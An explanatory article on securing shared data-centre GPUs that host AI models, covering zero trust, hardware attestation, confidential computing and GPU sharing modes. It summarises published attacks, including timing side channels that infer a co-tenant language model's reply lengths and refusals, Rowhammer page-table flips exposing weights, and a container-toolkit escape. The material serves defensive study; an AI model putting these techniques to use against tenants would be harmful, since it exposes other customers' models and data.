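# Securing shared AI data-centre GPUs: zero trust, hardware attestation and side-channel leaks

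## GPUs, tenants and the ways data can leak

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once, and most AI models train and run on them. They are expensive, and a single job often leaves much of one unused, so data-centre operators rent them out, whole or in fractions, to customers who have no reason to trust one another. Customers who share hardware are called tenants. The server, including its operating system and administrators, is the host. To protect tenants, operators use zero trust, a design that checks every access wherever it comes from, and hardware attestation, a signed report that lets a remote party verify a GPU's identity and state. Even with both, a tenant's information can leak through a side channel, an unintended signal such as timing.

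When two companies rent separate GPUs in the same server, one may be able to learn about the other's language model by timing its own memory reads. Each GPU has its own compute units and memory, but both use the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a language model on one GPU and a spy program on another. The spy had no password or administrator rights that would let it reach the model. It only timed how long its own GPU took to read its own buffer in main memory. Those reads slowed down while the victim's GPU was writing heavily to the same memory. From the length of the slow spells, the researchers estimated how long the model's replies were and, for models that keep refusals short, whether the model had refused the request. The attack works only if the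 victim writes to main memory steadily, and the spy got nothing usable from a production serving system that wrote in bursts.

### Inside the GPU and around it

A prompt sent to A's model first reaches an ordinary program on the server's CPU. That program cannot access the GPU directly, so it goes through the driver, which is privileged software on the CPU side. The driver allocates GPU memory, submits commands, moves data and keeps each program's memory separate (Lin, Yan and colleagues, *GPUBreach*, 2026). The GPU System Processor, a small co-processor on the GPU, runs trusted firmware that does part of this management.

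The prompt then crosses PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its add-in devices. On NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 GPU, PCIe carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction (NVIDIA, 2022). NVLink, NVIDIA's own link between GPUs, carries 900 gigabytes per second in total.

A GPU does its calculations in compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The server-module version of the H100 has 132 of them. Each has a small private L1 cache, and all of them share a 50-megabyte L2 cache. The GPU also has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips right beside the processor. Reads from L1 are fastest, reads from L2 are slower, and reads from HBM are slowest. Any program can time its own reads and so infer where the data was held, which makes shared caches a persistent security concern. NVIDIA lists the newer Rubin GPU with 224 compute units and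 288 gigabytes of HBM running at 19.2 terabytes per second, about six times the H100's memory bandwidth.

Work reaches the GPU as kernels, which in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, are functions that the CPU launches and the GPU runs. They are unrelated to the operating-system kernel, the privileged core of a system such as Linux.

Each CUDA program runs in its own context and uses only its own virtual addresses, which page tables map to physical ones. Looking up that map for every read would be slow, so the GPU keeps recent translations in a translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache that tenants may share. Lin and colleagues point out that NVIDIA GPUs store the page tables in GPU memory, alongside the data. Each entry also has a field that marks whether the page is in GPU memory or the host's main memory. Anyone who can alter an entry can therefore point it to someone else's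 data.

GPUs can also read and write main memory directly, without the CPU copying each byte, which is called direct memory access (DMA). A host-side unit called an IOMMU limits which host memory each device may reach. It has page tables and a translation cache, and when the cache lacks an entry, it has to read the tables from main memory. These reads are the weak point in the case of companies A and B. On the workstation where Song and colleagues traced the effect, each GPU had a separate IOMMU unit with its own cache, but both sets of tables sat in memory behind one controller, where the spy's reads queued along with the victim's traffic.

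### Processes, containers and virtual machines

A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating-system kernel keeps separate from the memory of other processes. A container is one or more processes packaged with their files and libraries and given a restricted view of the machine. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, describes containers as operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel, and a hypervisor is the software that runs several virtual machines on one server.

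For GPUs, the driver matters as much as the kernel. Containers on one host share a single GPU driver (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026, *PAGE404*), while virtual machines that split a GPU through NVIDIA's vGPU software each run their own driver.

| Neighbours | Operating-system kernel | GPU driver |
|---|---|---|
| Two processes on one machine | shared | shared |
| Two containers on one host | shared | shared |
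| Two virtual machines with a share of one GPU each | separate | one per guest, above a common host-side layer |
| Two virtual machines with a whole GPU each | separate | separate |

NVIDIA's vGPU software does not support Arm processors. For the GH200, a module that joins an Arm CPU to a Hopper GPU, Nazaraliyev and colleagues therefore treat a container with its own GPU partition as the strongest separation a customer can get.

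CyberDefenders' *Containerization* explains that an attacker must defeat the hypervisor to break out of a virtual machine, whereas one who breaks out of a container lands on the host beside every other container there. *NVIDIAScape*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2025, describes a flaw in the toolkit that connects containers to NVIDIA GPUs. A malicious container could use it to gain full control of the host, and with it the models and data of every other customer on the machine. NVIDIA has since patched the flaw, which scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, but Wiz had reported a similar one the year before and recommends putting at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization, between customers. The payment-card industry's guidance, discussed in raesene's (2022) *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security*, likewise asks operators to consider hypervisor-level isolation or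 a dedicated sandbox for high-risk work.

A hypervisor separates software, but two virtual machines on one GPU still run on the same chip and may share its caches or queues.

### What a thief would want, and where it sits

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) sorts attackers' targets into a model's architecture, its parameters and its inputs. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training produces. According to the survey, training the largest models costs more than $100 million, so a thief who copies the weights gets the result of that training without paying for it. Outputs and cryptographic keys are also targets.

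Encryption protects all of this on disk and on the network. It normally has to come off before the model can answer anything, because compute units work on plain numbers. (Homomorphic encryption, which calculates on encrypted data, is an exception, but a slow one.)

| Target | Where it sits in plain form while the model runs |
|---|---|
| Weights | GPU memory, and main memory while the model loads |
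| Model design | program files in main memory, kernel code in GPU memory |
| Prompts | main memory as text; GPU memory as tokens and in the KV cache |
| Outputs | GPU memory during generation, then main memory |
| Keys | main memory of the program that uses them; GPU memory if the GPU does the cryptography |

The KV cache stores intermediate results so that a language model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. It grows with the conversation, and operators often move part of it to main memory, so traces of a prompt may be in both GPU memory and main memory, on either side of the PCIe link. An attacker can also reconstruct much of the model's design without reading any files, because the number and size of its layers affect how long each step takes.

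### Who the attacker is

The co-tenant rents capacity on the same GPU or server and runs ordinary programs there. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the co-tenant could allocate memory and read a clock. It had no administrator rights or access to the GPU's performance counters, and it could not send requests to the victim's model.

The host operator controls the machine's operating system, hypervisor, driver and scheduling. This may be a dishonest employee of the cloud provider or an intruder who has taken over the host. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes the powers designers must assume this attacker has when they build a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that the host should be unable to read. For Intel's version, they assume the attacker can run any privileged instruction, start, pause and destroy protected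 programs at will, and control memory mapping and devices.

A person with physical access can attach probes, swap components or record emissions. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered the weights of convolutional layers from the electromagnetic emissions of NVIDIA GPUs. Software boundaries do not stop a probe next to the chip from recording these emissions.

The last attacker is an outsider with stolen credentials, who needs no presence on the server. With an engineer's password or access token, this attacker can request the model weights through the usual route and get whatever that engineer would get. Partitioning a cache doesn't stop this attack, and the main defence is to check every access.

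Attackers can move from one category to another. A co-tenant who exploits a flaw like the one Wiz found gains a host operator's access within minutes, and an outsider with a stolen cloud account can rent a neighbouring GPU. A guarantee that protects only against co-tenants therefore fails once one of them breaks out to the host.

### Leaks and faults

A side channel is an unintended signal from which an attacker infers a victim's secrets. The older definition in NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* entry concerns leakage from a "physical cryptosystem", but GPU researchers now use the term for leakage of any secret. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports a side channel between two partitions of a single H100. Whenever a program in one partition launches a kernel, one kind of memory read in the other partition runs slower. Language models differ in their pattern of launches, so an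 attacker in the second partition who times their own reads can work out which model is running and estimate the number of input and output tokens.

In a covert channel, two programs cooperate to pass data across a boundary meant to stop them. Gu and colleagues built one using the same slowdown. The sender triggers it for a 1 and stays idle for a 0, and the receiver times its reads. *Side Channels*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, distinguishes side channels, which leak data by accident, from covert channels, which leak it deliberately. To use a covert channel, an attacker must already have a program inside the victim's environment, such as a tampered library that can read a key but has no network connection to send it out. Because the sender makes the signal as clear as it can, a covert channel's speed is at best a rough upper limit on how fast a passive spy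 could get data from the same signal.

A direct memory leak exposes the victim's actual data, so the attacker doesn't have to infer it. The standard example is leftover data, where a program receives GPU memory that was not cleared after the previous program ended. Wang and Oswald judge that GPUs have historically been weaker than CPUs on this point.

In a fault attack, the attacker causes errors in the hardware. The best-known method is Rowhammer, which rapidly accesses one row of memory cells to drain charge from neighbouring rows until bits flip. Lin and colleagues flipped bits in their own program's page table so that an entry pointed at another page table, which let them read and write the whole GPU memory, including another program's secret keys and a language model's weights. Clearing memory between tenants would not have prevented this leak. Their card, an RTX A6000, had its error-correcting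 memory switched off, but *GPUThor* (2026) describes a takeover of the host with it switched on.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Several defences rely on hashes, digital signatures and certificates. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file produces an entirely different hash, and a good function makes it infeasible to construct two files with the same hash, so the hash serves as a fingerprint. A digital signature ties a message to its signer, who computes it from the message's hash and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can check the signature. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a public key belongs to a given device or organisation. The authority's own key may have a certificate from a higher authority, and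 the chain ends at a root key that the checker has to take on trust. Firmware with a serious bug can still have a stable hash and a valid signature, so these checks don't show that it is safe.

### How researchers score an attack

Balanced accuracy suits yes-or-no questions where one answer is much more common than the other. It averages the accuracy on true yes cases and the accuracy on true no cases. Suppose a model refuses 50 prompts in 1,000. An attacker who always guesses "not refused" is right 95% of the time, but has a balanced accuracy of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Song and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955 on refusals.

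F1 combines precision, the share of the attacker's claims that are true, with recall, the share of the true cases that the attacker finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 of about 0.62. Whether a score is good depends on the number of possible answers. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a spy program tried to identify which of 20 models another program was training on the same GPU. Its F1 averaged 94.40%, dropped to an average of 73.74% when other programs added noise, and fell to 50.16% in the worst case. Blind guessing among 20 equally common models would give about 5%, so the spy did better than chance even in the worst case.

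Rank correlation (Spearman's version) measures whether the attacker puts things in the right order. For n items without ties, with d the gap between an item's true rank and its estimated rank,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Song and colleagues report a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) of 0.99 between estimated and actual reply lengths. This means the estimates put replies in nearly perfect order of length, but ρ does not measure the error in tokens. With four replies, the correct order gives a ρ of 1 even if every estimated length is wrong, and swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.8. The full procedure also failed on about a third of fresh victim processes because the software could not tell where one reply ended and the next began.

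Bits per second measures a covert channel, and it needs an error rate beside it. If each bit flips independently with probability p, a channel that sends R raw bits per second can carry at most

C = R × (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

reliable bits per second. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent 8,500 bits per second between two partitions of one GPU with 1.5% errors, which leaves about 7,500. At that rate a 256-bit key crosses in about 0.03 seconds. The weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, would take most of a year. Over the 20-bit-per-second channel between separate GPUs that Song and colleagues built, the key needs 13 seconds and the weights about 350 years.

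## What zero trust asks of a GPU cluster

Organisations used to defend their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall kept strangers out, but an intruder who got past it, perhaps with a stolen password, could move from machine to machine with little to stop them. Under zero trust, a term John Kindervag coined while at the research firm Forrester, nobody is trusted just for being inside the network.

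*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard reference, published by NIST in August 2020, describes zero trust as a set of ideas for reducing uncertainty in access decisions. The system decides on each request separately, grants only the privileges the task needs, and treats the network as compromised.

### Deciding on access and enforcing it

In NIST's model, a policy decision point decides whether to allow each request, using the organisation's rules and what it knows about the user, the program and the device. A policy enforcement point sits in the traffic path and opens, monitors and closes the connection. Because the two are separate, one set of rules can govern many enforcement points, and an attacker who takes over one of them can't rewrite the rules for the others.

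An access check can't restrict what happens after someone passes it. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then mix freely in the boarding area. They call such an area an implicit trust zone and want it as small as possible. On a GPU cluster, the zone's size depends on where the operator puts the check. If the only check comes when the cluster admits a job to a server, every container on that server is in the same zone, and a flaw like the one Wiz found in NVIDIA's container toolkit exposes them all. Adding a check before each release of a decryption key shrinks the zone to the one virtual machine that receives the key.

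### The seven tenets on a cluster

Many operators run their clusters with Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run together. Its control plane accepts requests and assigns pods to servers. NIST's seven tenets of zero trust are not specific to any hardware, but they apply fairly directly to such a cluster.

| NIST tenet | On a GPU cluster |
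|---|---|
| Every data source and computing service is a resource | GPUs, weight files, checkpoints, the scheduler and each model's endpoint have their own access rules |
| All communication needs protection, wherever it takes place | Jobs authenticate each other and encrypt traffic even within one rack |
| Access covers one session and the least privilege the task needs | A fine-tuning job can read one base model and write to one folder until it ends |
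| A dynamic policy decides, using identity, device state and behaviour | The rules consider who submitted the job, what software it runs and on which server |
| The organisation monitors the integrity of all its assets | A server with outdated GPU firmware gets no sensitive work |
| Authentication and authorisation come before access and continue during it | A long training run faces repeated checks |
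| The organisation collects information and uses it to improve security | Logs record which job requested which weights, and from which server |

Most requests inside a cluster come from programs, so programs need identities too. A password in a configuration file is a poor identity because anyone who copies the file can use it. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) proposes a Kubernetes design that ties identity to code. The hardware measures a program's software, and the program gets a certificate only if the measurement matches a known-good value. Other programs in the cluster refuse connections from any program without one.

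Least privilege applies to the scheduler as well. It has to place, start and stop jobs, but it doesn't need to read their memory or keys. In an ordinary cluster, an administrator's credentials may be enough to read both. In the design by Asad and colleagues, the control plane can still send a server any container to run, but a component on the server checks each image against a signed list and rejects any that aren't on it.

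Network segmentation, which divides a network into parts and limits traffic between them, is still useful, but being in the right segment is no longer a reason for trust. OpenAI's research clusters, which run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, combine separate networks with a central identity service, role-based permissions and rules on which workloads may enter the cluster, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

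Device health is harder to handle because a training run can last for weeks. If a serious flaw in the GPU's firmware is disclosed on day three, NIST's sixth tenet implies that the cluster should reassess the run's access immediately. But if the only health check took place before the key was handed over, refusing access later does not take the key back, and someone has to stop the job. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to protect models against the most capable states, therefore calls for continuous attestation with tamper-evident logs.

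The tenets have two limits that matter for rented GPUs. Rose and colleagues wrote them for work within an organisation or with its partners, not for anonymous members of the public. A cloud operator can't dictate how a customer who signed up with a credit card manages their laptop. Access rules also apply only to requests, and a side-channel spy need not make any. The spy program in the experiment by Song and colleagues read only its own buffer, so even a perfect policy engine would have approved each of its actions.

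### When the host is the suspect

In NIST's sense of zero trust, the organisation that owns the resources writes the access rules and enforces them. Vendors of confidential computing use the term differently. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that "eliminates implicit trust in the underlying host infrastructure". In this design, the server's operator is among the untrusted parties, and trusted execution environments provide the protection.

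A system can satisfy one meaning of zero trust and fail the other. A cluster that checks every login and every job follows NIST's access rules, but the tenant is still exposed to the host if administrators can copy GPU memory. The host can't read a model that runs in a trusted execution environment, but anyone who finds the model's address can use it if the system doesn't check who is sending requests.

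Zero trust and confidential computing can conflict. NIST's seventh tenet of zero trust encourages an operator to collect as much information as possible about its systems, but a confidential virtual machine hides its contents from the operator's scanners. The operator is therefore less able to tell whether a tenant is mining cryptocurrency or preparing an attack.

Vendors' products differ in which parties they exclude from the trust boundary. NVIDIA also offers a mode for AI labs that rent a dedicated server and run all the software on it. This mode excludes the infrastructure owner, but the lab's own host software and administrators stay inside the boundary.

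### Three parties who distrust each other

Suppose a hospital wants to run a developer's secret model on a cloud provider's servers. NVIDIA describes a three-way distrust in this kind of arrangement:

- The developer fears that the cloud provider's administrators will steal the weights.
- The cloud provider fears that the developer's or the hospital's software is malicious and will attack the server.
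- The hospital fears that the cloud provider will read patient data, or that the developer will leak or misuse it.

A paper on confidential inference published by Anthropic describes the same three parties but gives the service provider a different aim. The provider wants to be able to assure the other two that it can't access their weights and data, so it has a commercial reason to block its own access.

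NVIDIA's zero-trust reference architecture is a tested blueprint that combines its GPUs with open-source software called Confidential Containers. Version 1.0.0 came out in May 2026. NVIDIA lists six pillars. The first is a hardware root of trust, made up of a CPU's trusted execution environment and a confidential GPU. The second is Kata Containers, software that wraps each pod in its own small virtual machine. This also helps the cloud provider, because the tenant's code no longer shares the host's kernel. The third is a stripped-down operating system inside that virtual machine, with few components for an attacker to exploit. The fourth is an attestation service, which checks the hardware's evidence before a key broker releases any secrets. The fifth is a protected workload lifecycle, in which the virtual machine itself downloads encrypted and signed software into protected memory. The sixth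 is integration with Kubernetes, which is mainly a convenience that lets customers keep their existing applications.

NVIDIA says the architecture does not protect against application bugs, or against an operator who shuts the workload down or refuses to schedule it. It also doesn't cover isolation that relies on software alone, and it leaves network connections between applications and the choice of secure storage to the customer. NVIDIA's documentation for the architecture also excludes most physical attacks and warns that settings supplied by the control plane can be manipulated unless the customer seals them. Neither list includes side channels. Asad and colleagues, whose design relies on the same kinds of hardware, do include them and think current confidential virtual machines do not fully prevent timing attacks.

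According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, confidential mode supports neither vGPU nor Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits one GPU into partitions. A tenant who wants protection from the host therefore has to take at least one whole GPU. Every GPU on a server also has to be in confidential mode.

The architecture serves the hospital less well than the developer. The developer keeps exclusive control of its weights and source code, so the hospital can use a hash to verify that an approved program is running, but can't read the program to see what it does with a patient's record. The virtual-machine version of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that high-assurance deployments may need a source review or an outside audit, especially where code handles customers' data. Without either, the hospital's main safeguard is its control over where outputs and logs can go.

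### Loading encrypted weights, one decision at a time

In this example, the hospital's engineer asks the cluster to start the developer's model. The request meets several gates, and different parties control them.

1. **May this engineer start the model?** Kubernetes checks the engineer's identity and role. A thief with the engineer's credentials would pass.
2. **Which server should run it?** The scheduler looks for one labelled as having confidential GPUs. The operator controls those labels and could falsify them, but at this point the server holds no secrets.
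3. **What may run inside?** The host starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns it a GPU. The virtual machine fetches the software and verifies its signature. An agent inside it enforces a fixed policy on the host's commands, so an administrator can't simply open a shell in the running container.
4. **May this virtual machine have the key?** The attestation service compares reports from the CPU and GPU with reference values, in a protocol that a later section explains. It acts as the decision point, and the key broker enforces the result. If the thief has altered the software, the measurements should no longer match and the broker keeps the key.
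5. **Who may read the weights?** Storage can hand the encrypted file to anyone, because only a machine with the key can use it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link.
6. **Who may send prompts?** This is a separate decision, and in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for containers it belongs to the data owner, who controls callers, outputs and logs.

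A thief who deploys the approved software unchanged passes the first five gates but gets only a running model, without a copy of its weights. The thief can still query the model many times to train an imitation, and no hardware check prevents this. An attacker who can edit the reference values is more dangerous, because they can approve altered software and the broker will then release the key to it. The developer therefore has good reason to control the reference values itself or give that control to someone independent of the cloud provider.

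### The proposals of 2024 and what followed

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for trusted computing for AI accelerators, isolation of networks and tenants, better data-centre security, AI-specific audits, AI for cyber defence, and continued research with redundant controls. OpenAI hoped that GPUs would be able to prove they are genuine and unaltered, and that weights would stay encrypted until they are loaded onto the GPU. It also wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a user could encrypt a prompt for the specific GPUs that will process it. It called the technology nascent and its success "far from given".

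The first property now exists in commercial products. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists device attestation for its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The second is only partly in place, because NVIDIA's architecture decrypts the weights in the virtual machine's main memory before they reach the GPU. Asad and colleagues come close to the third. Their clients can encrypt a request so that only a pool of attested virtual machines can read it, but the recipients are virtual machines, not individual GPUs.

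The US research institute RAND (2024) published five security levels for model weights after interviewing 32 experts. The levels describe the attackers a system should withstand. Four also specify a stage in the *Zero Trust Maturity Model* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | CISA zero-trust stage |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Traditional |
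| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Initial |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Advanced |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups | Optimal |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No higher stage; keeps SL4's controls |

SL4 is the first of RAND's security levels to include confidential computing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as a strategic next step, although RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024. The experts agreed much less about the top levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND itself judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

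The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of its draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, in March 2026. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could reach SL5 within six months of choosing to. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The contributors, who do not necessarily endorse the whole draft, include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer.

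At this level the draft brings back the traditional network perimeter. It disconnects the lab's most sensitive network from the outside world and puts the weights in enclaves with a hardware limit on outgoing data. The limit works because weights are large. RAND estimates that frontier models are terabytes in size, and one terabyte would take about three months to send at one megabit per second. The draft has not yet set a figure for the limit. The limit also makes it harder to train one model across several sites, because large transfers between enclaves would have to be moved on encrypted physical media.

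Thiergart and colleagues also find current chips inadequate. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment. Under the draft, the accelerator itself would control both, so that it could shut out even a compromised host. One open question in the draft is whether suitable chips will be available in time.

Laboratories have adopted parts of this programme. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta all run confidential inference in production. OpenAI has promised hardware-backed security and zero-trust architecture for its partnerships with other countries, but its published outline doesn't explain how either works. Governments have contributed specialists' advice and existing standards to the SL5 draft, such as NIST's catalogue of security controls and the US intelligence community's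 rules for secure rooms. The draft says labs may need more than this. Private companies lack the government's powers to vet staff, and only the government and its contractors can obtain the encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies to its highest grade.

### Who customers still have to trust

These measures move some trust from the cloud operator to the chip vendor, and tenants must still trust other parties as well.

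| Party | What customers rely on it for |
|---|---|
| CPU maker (AMD or Intel) | Encrypting the virtual machine's memory and signing honest reports about it |
| GPU maker (NVIDIA) | Sound hardware and firmware, and often the service that checks the GPU's reports |
| Whoever physically runs the servers | Not probing the memory or swapping components |
| Key-release authority | Correct reference values and a sensible policy on who gets keys |
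| Authors of the software in the virtual machine | Code without exploitable bugs |
| Model provider, from the data owner's side | Handling prompts and outputs as agreed |
| Infrastructure operator | Keeping the service running |

Confidential computing still makes a tenant's memory harder to read. On an ordinary server, any administrator can read it with their normal access, and so can an intruder with a stolen administrator password. On a confidential server, either of them needs a flaw in the hardware or software, help from another party in the table, or physical access to the machine. Fewer people have any of these, and using them takes more effort.

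The drawback is that this concentrates trust in NVIDIA, which designs the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and can also run the service that checks the reports. A serious mistake or stolen signing key there could affect customers of every cloud at once, whereas a corrupt administrator at one provider affects only that provider's customers.

Physical access is the most awkward case because the company that installs the servers usually also runs the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues trust Amazon, Microsoft or Google with the physical hardware but not with the hypervisor. They cite three attacks published in 2024 and 2025 (BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.Fail) that used physical access to running hardware to defeat current trusted execution environments. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a rogue administrator at a cloud provider, but much less well against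 a provider willing to tamper with its own machines.

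## Ways to share a GPU and what each one separates

By default, programs take turns on an NVIDIA GPU, and each gets the entire chip during its turn. Kim and colleagues point out that this wastes capacity when a program needs only a fraction of the chip. Cloud providers also compete on price, and part of a GPU is cheaper to rent than a whole one. Google Cloud rents out as little as one-eighth of a Blackwell GPU, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026).

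The separation between customers sharing a GPU depends on how the operator divides the chip. A customer who can't read another's memory may still be able to use up the GPU's memory, slow the other customer's program, crash it or learn something from its timing. NVIDIA's *Concepts*, part of its MIG manual, compares sharing modes on memory protection, memory bandwidth, compute performance and errors, but not on timing leaks.

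### Passthrough

In passthrough, the hypervisor assigns one or more whole GPUs to one virtual machine, and only the driver inside that machine uses them. It also sets the IOMMU so that each GPU can reach only its own virtual machine's memory. This is the strongest ordinary separation because no other tenant runs anything on the chip. Tenants on the same server still share main memory, and this sharing was enough for the spy in Song and colleagues' experiment.

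A GPU in passthrough is also later reassigned to another tenant, and a malicious customer could try to leave the card damaged or its firmware altered. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that NVIDIA prevents tenants from gaining permanent administrative access to the GPU and works with cloud providers so that no customer can leave it unusable for the next one.

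### Time slicing

By default, two programs on the same GPU take turns. The driver groups each program's pending work and puts the groups on a list. A hardware scheduler on the GPU goes through the list and activates each group in turn for a short slice of time. Kim and colleagues explain that only one program's context can be active during a slice, so that program has all the compute units.

Separate address spaces stop one program from reading another's data directly, but every program's data stays in GPU memory between turns, and time slicing doesn't limit how much memory each program can use. If one program allocates 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, the others have only 10 left to share. Cache and TLB entries can also remain after a program's turn ends, and an attacker may be able to detect them through timing.

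### MPS

With MPS, programs connect as clients to a shared server and run inside its context, so their kernels can execute at the same time instead of taking turns. The maximum is 48 clients, according to NVIDIA. Memory protection still stops one client from reading another's data, and the operator can limit each client to a percentage of the compute units.

That limit doesn't reserve particular units, and clients still share the scheduling hardware, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and caches. MPS also has no error isolation, so a fault in one client's program can bring down the others. NVIDIA built it for cooperating processes, such as the parts of one scientific simulation, and it is a poor choice for tenants who distrust each other.

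### MIG

MIG, which NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere generation in 2020, divides the hardware itself. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, each partition has its own L2 cache banks, memory controllers and ports on the crossbar (the on-chip network between compute units and memory). A tenant who floods their cache or saturates their memory should therefore not affect another tenant's speed.

Partitions come in fixed sizes. A 40-gigabyte A100 has eight memory slices of 5 gigabytes each, but only seven compute slices. A partition with the 3g.20gb profile has three compute slices and 20 gigabytes of memory. Two of these come closest to splitting the GPU in half, but each has only three-sevenths of the compute units, and one compute slice stays idle. Seven of the smallest partitions use all the compute slices and leave one memory slice idle.

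An operator can split a partition further, into what NVIDIA calls compute instances. Each has its own compute units but shares memory and copy engines with the others in the partition. Customers who share a partition therefore don't get the separate memory paths that NVIDIA advertises for MIG. A customer who wants them needs a whole partition, which NVIDIA calls a GPU instance.

Even whole partitions share some hardware. Zhang, Allen and colleagues showed in 2023 that partitions of an A100 share the last level of the TLB. Nazaraliyev and colleagues examined the counters on the GH200 that track which pages of host memory the GPU uses most, so that the driver can move those pages closer. One process could use up the pool of counters by touching about 360 to 380 pages, and this worked equally well across partitions. NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue,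 partly because the leak is coarse.

The operator can assign partitions to containers, to a virtual machine that has the whole GPU by passthrough, or to several virtual machines through vGPU. With containers, software permissions on the host determine which tenant can open which partition. NVIDIA (2021) said in an early edition of its manual that anyone with system-administration privileges on the host automatically has access to every partition. An intruder with those privileges doesn't need to break the hardware boundary between partitions.

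### vGPU

In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang explain that vGPU uses a manager program in the hypervisor to give each virtual machine a fixed part of the GPU's memory. Each virtual machine has what looks like a physical GPU, but the virtual machines take turns on the compute units under one of three scheduling policies.

The scheduling policy affects how much one tenant's speed depends on what the others are doing. When two virtual machines are running on a GPU with room for four, the default policy, best effort, makes them compete for time, and one can use the whole GPU while the other is idle. Equal share gives each half the time. Fixed share gives each a quarter, as if all four were running.

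Dividing GPU memory into fixed shares doesn't divide the address-translation hardware. On the NVIDIA A10, which Jin and colleagues call the usual choice for vGPU in clouds, all the compute units share one last-level translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When they reported attacks that use it, NVIDIA replied that this was not a bug, but that newer architectures would have better TLB isolation. Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr all offer shared GPUs of this kind. One reason for offering them is that MIG on chips such as the A100 doesn't support graphics, which virtual desktops need.

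Newer products combine the two methods. In a MIG-backed vGPU, the virtual machine's share sits inside a hardware partition. Version 19.0 of NVIDIA's vGPU software added graphics support for these vGPUs and the option of time slicing inside a partition. A customer who buys a MIG-backed vGPU may therefore be separated in hardware from most of the GPU's users but still take turns with a few of them on the same partition.

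### One model server for many users

Most customers of an AI service share a GPU without renting any part of it. They send prompts to one server program, which processes requests from different users together in batches. All the prompts are in one process with one address space, so the GPU's memory protection doesn't separate one user's data from another's.

When an inference server batches requests from several users, only the server's code keeps them apart. If a bug mixes up two entries in a batch, one user can receive another's answer, and the hardware can't detect the mistake. NVIDIA's nearest equivalent to this kind of sharing is the CUDA stream, a queue of work inside one program. NVIDIA warns that streams offer little isolation and that an error in one affects the whole process. Running the server in a confidential virtual machine hides the prompts from the host, but it doesn't add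 a boundary between users.

### "Half a GPU" in a scheduler

Kubernetes normally counts GPUs in whole numbers. A pod requests a number of GPUs, and the scheduler looks for a server with that many free. To offer fractions of a GPU, operators install tools that change what the scheduler counts.

The simplest method is to advertise one physical GPU as several. For example, NVIDIA's Kubernetes plugin can present a GPU as four "replicas", so four pods can each hold one. The pods share the GPU through ordinary time slicing, so a pod with one replica is not guaranteed a quarter of the compute time or memory.

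Run:ai, a scheduling company that NVIDIA bought in 2024, lets a pod request a fraction of a GPU, such as 0.5. In 2025 NVIDIA released the core of Run:ai's scheduler as open source under the name KAI Scheduler. KAI adds up the fractions that pods have requested on each GPU and places no more pods there once the total reaches one. According to its documentation, KAI neither enforces the memory limit nor isolates the processes, so it relies on each program to stay within its share. Run:ai's commercial platform does enforce a memory limit, in software. This stops one program from taking all the memory, but programs on the same GPU still share its compute units and caches.

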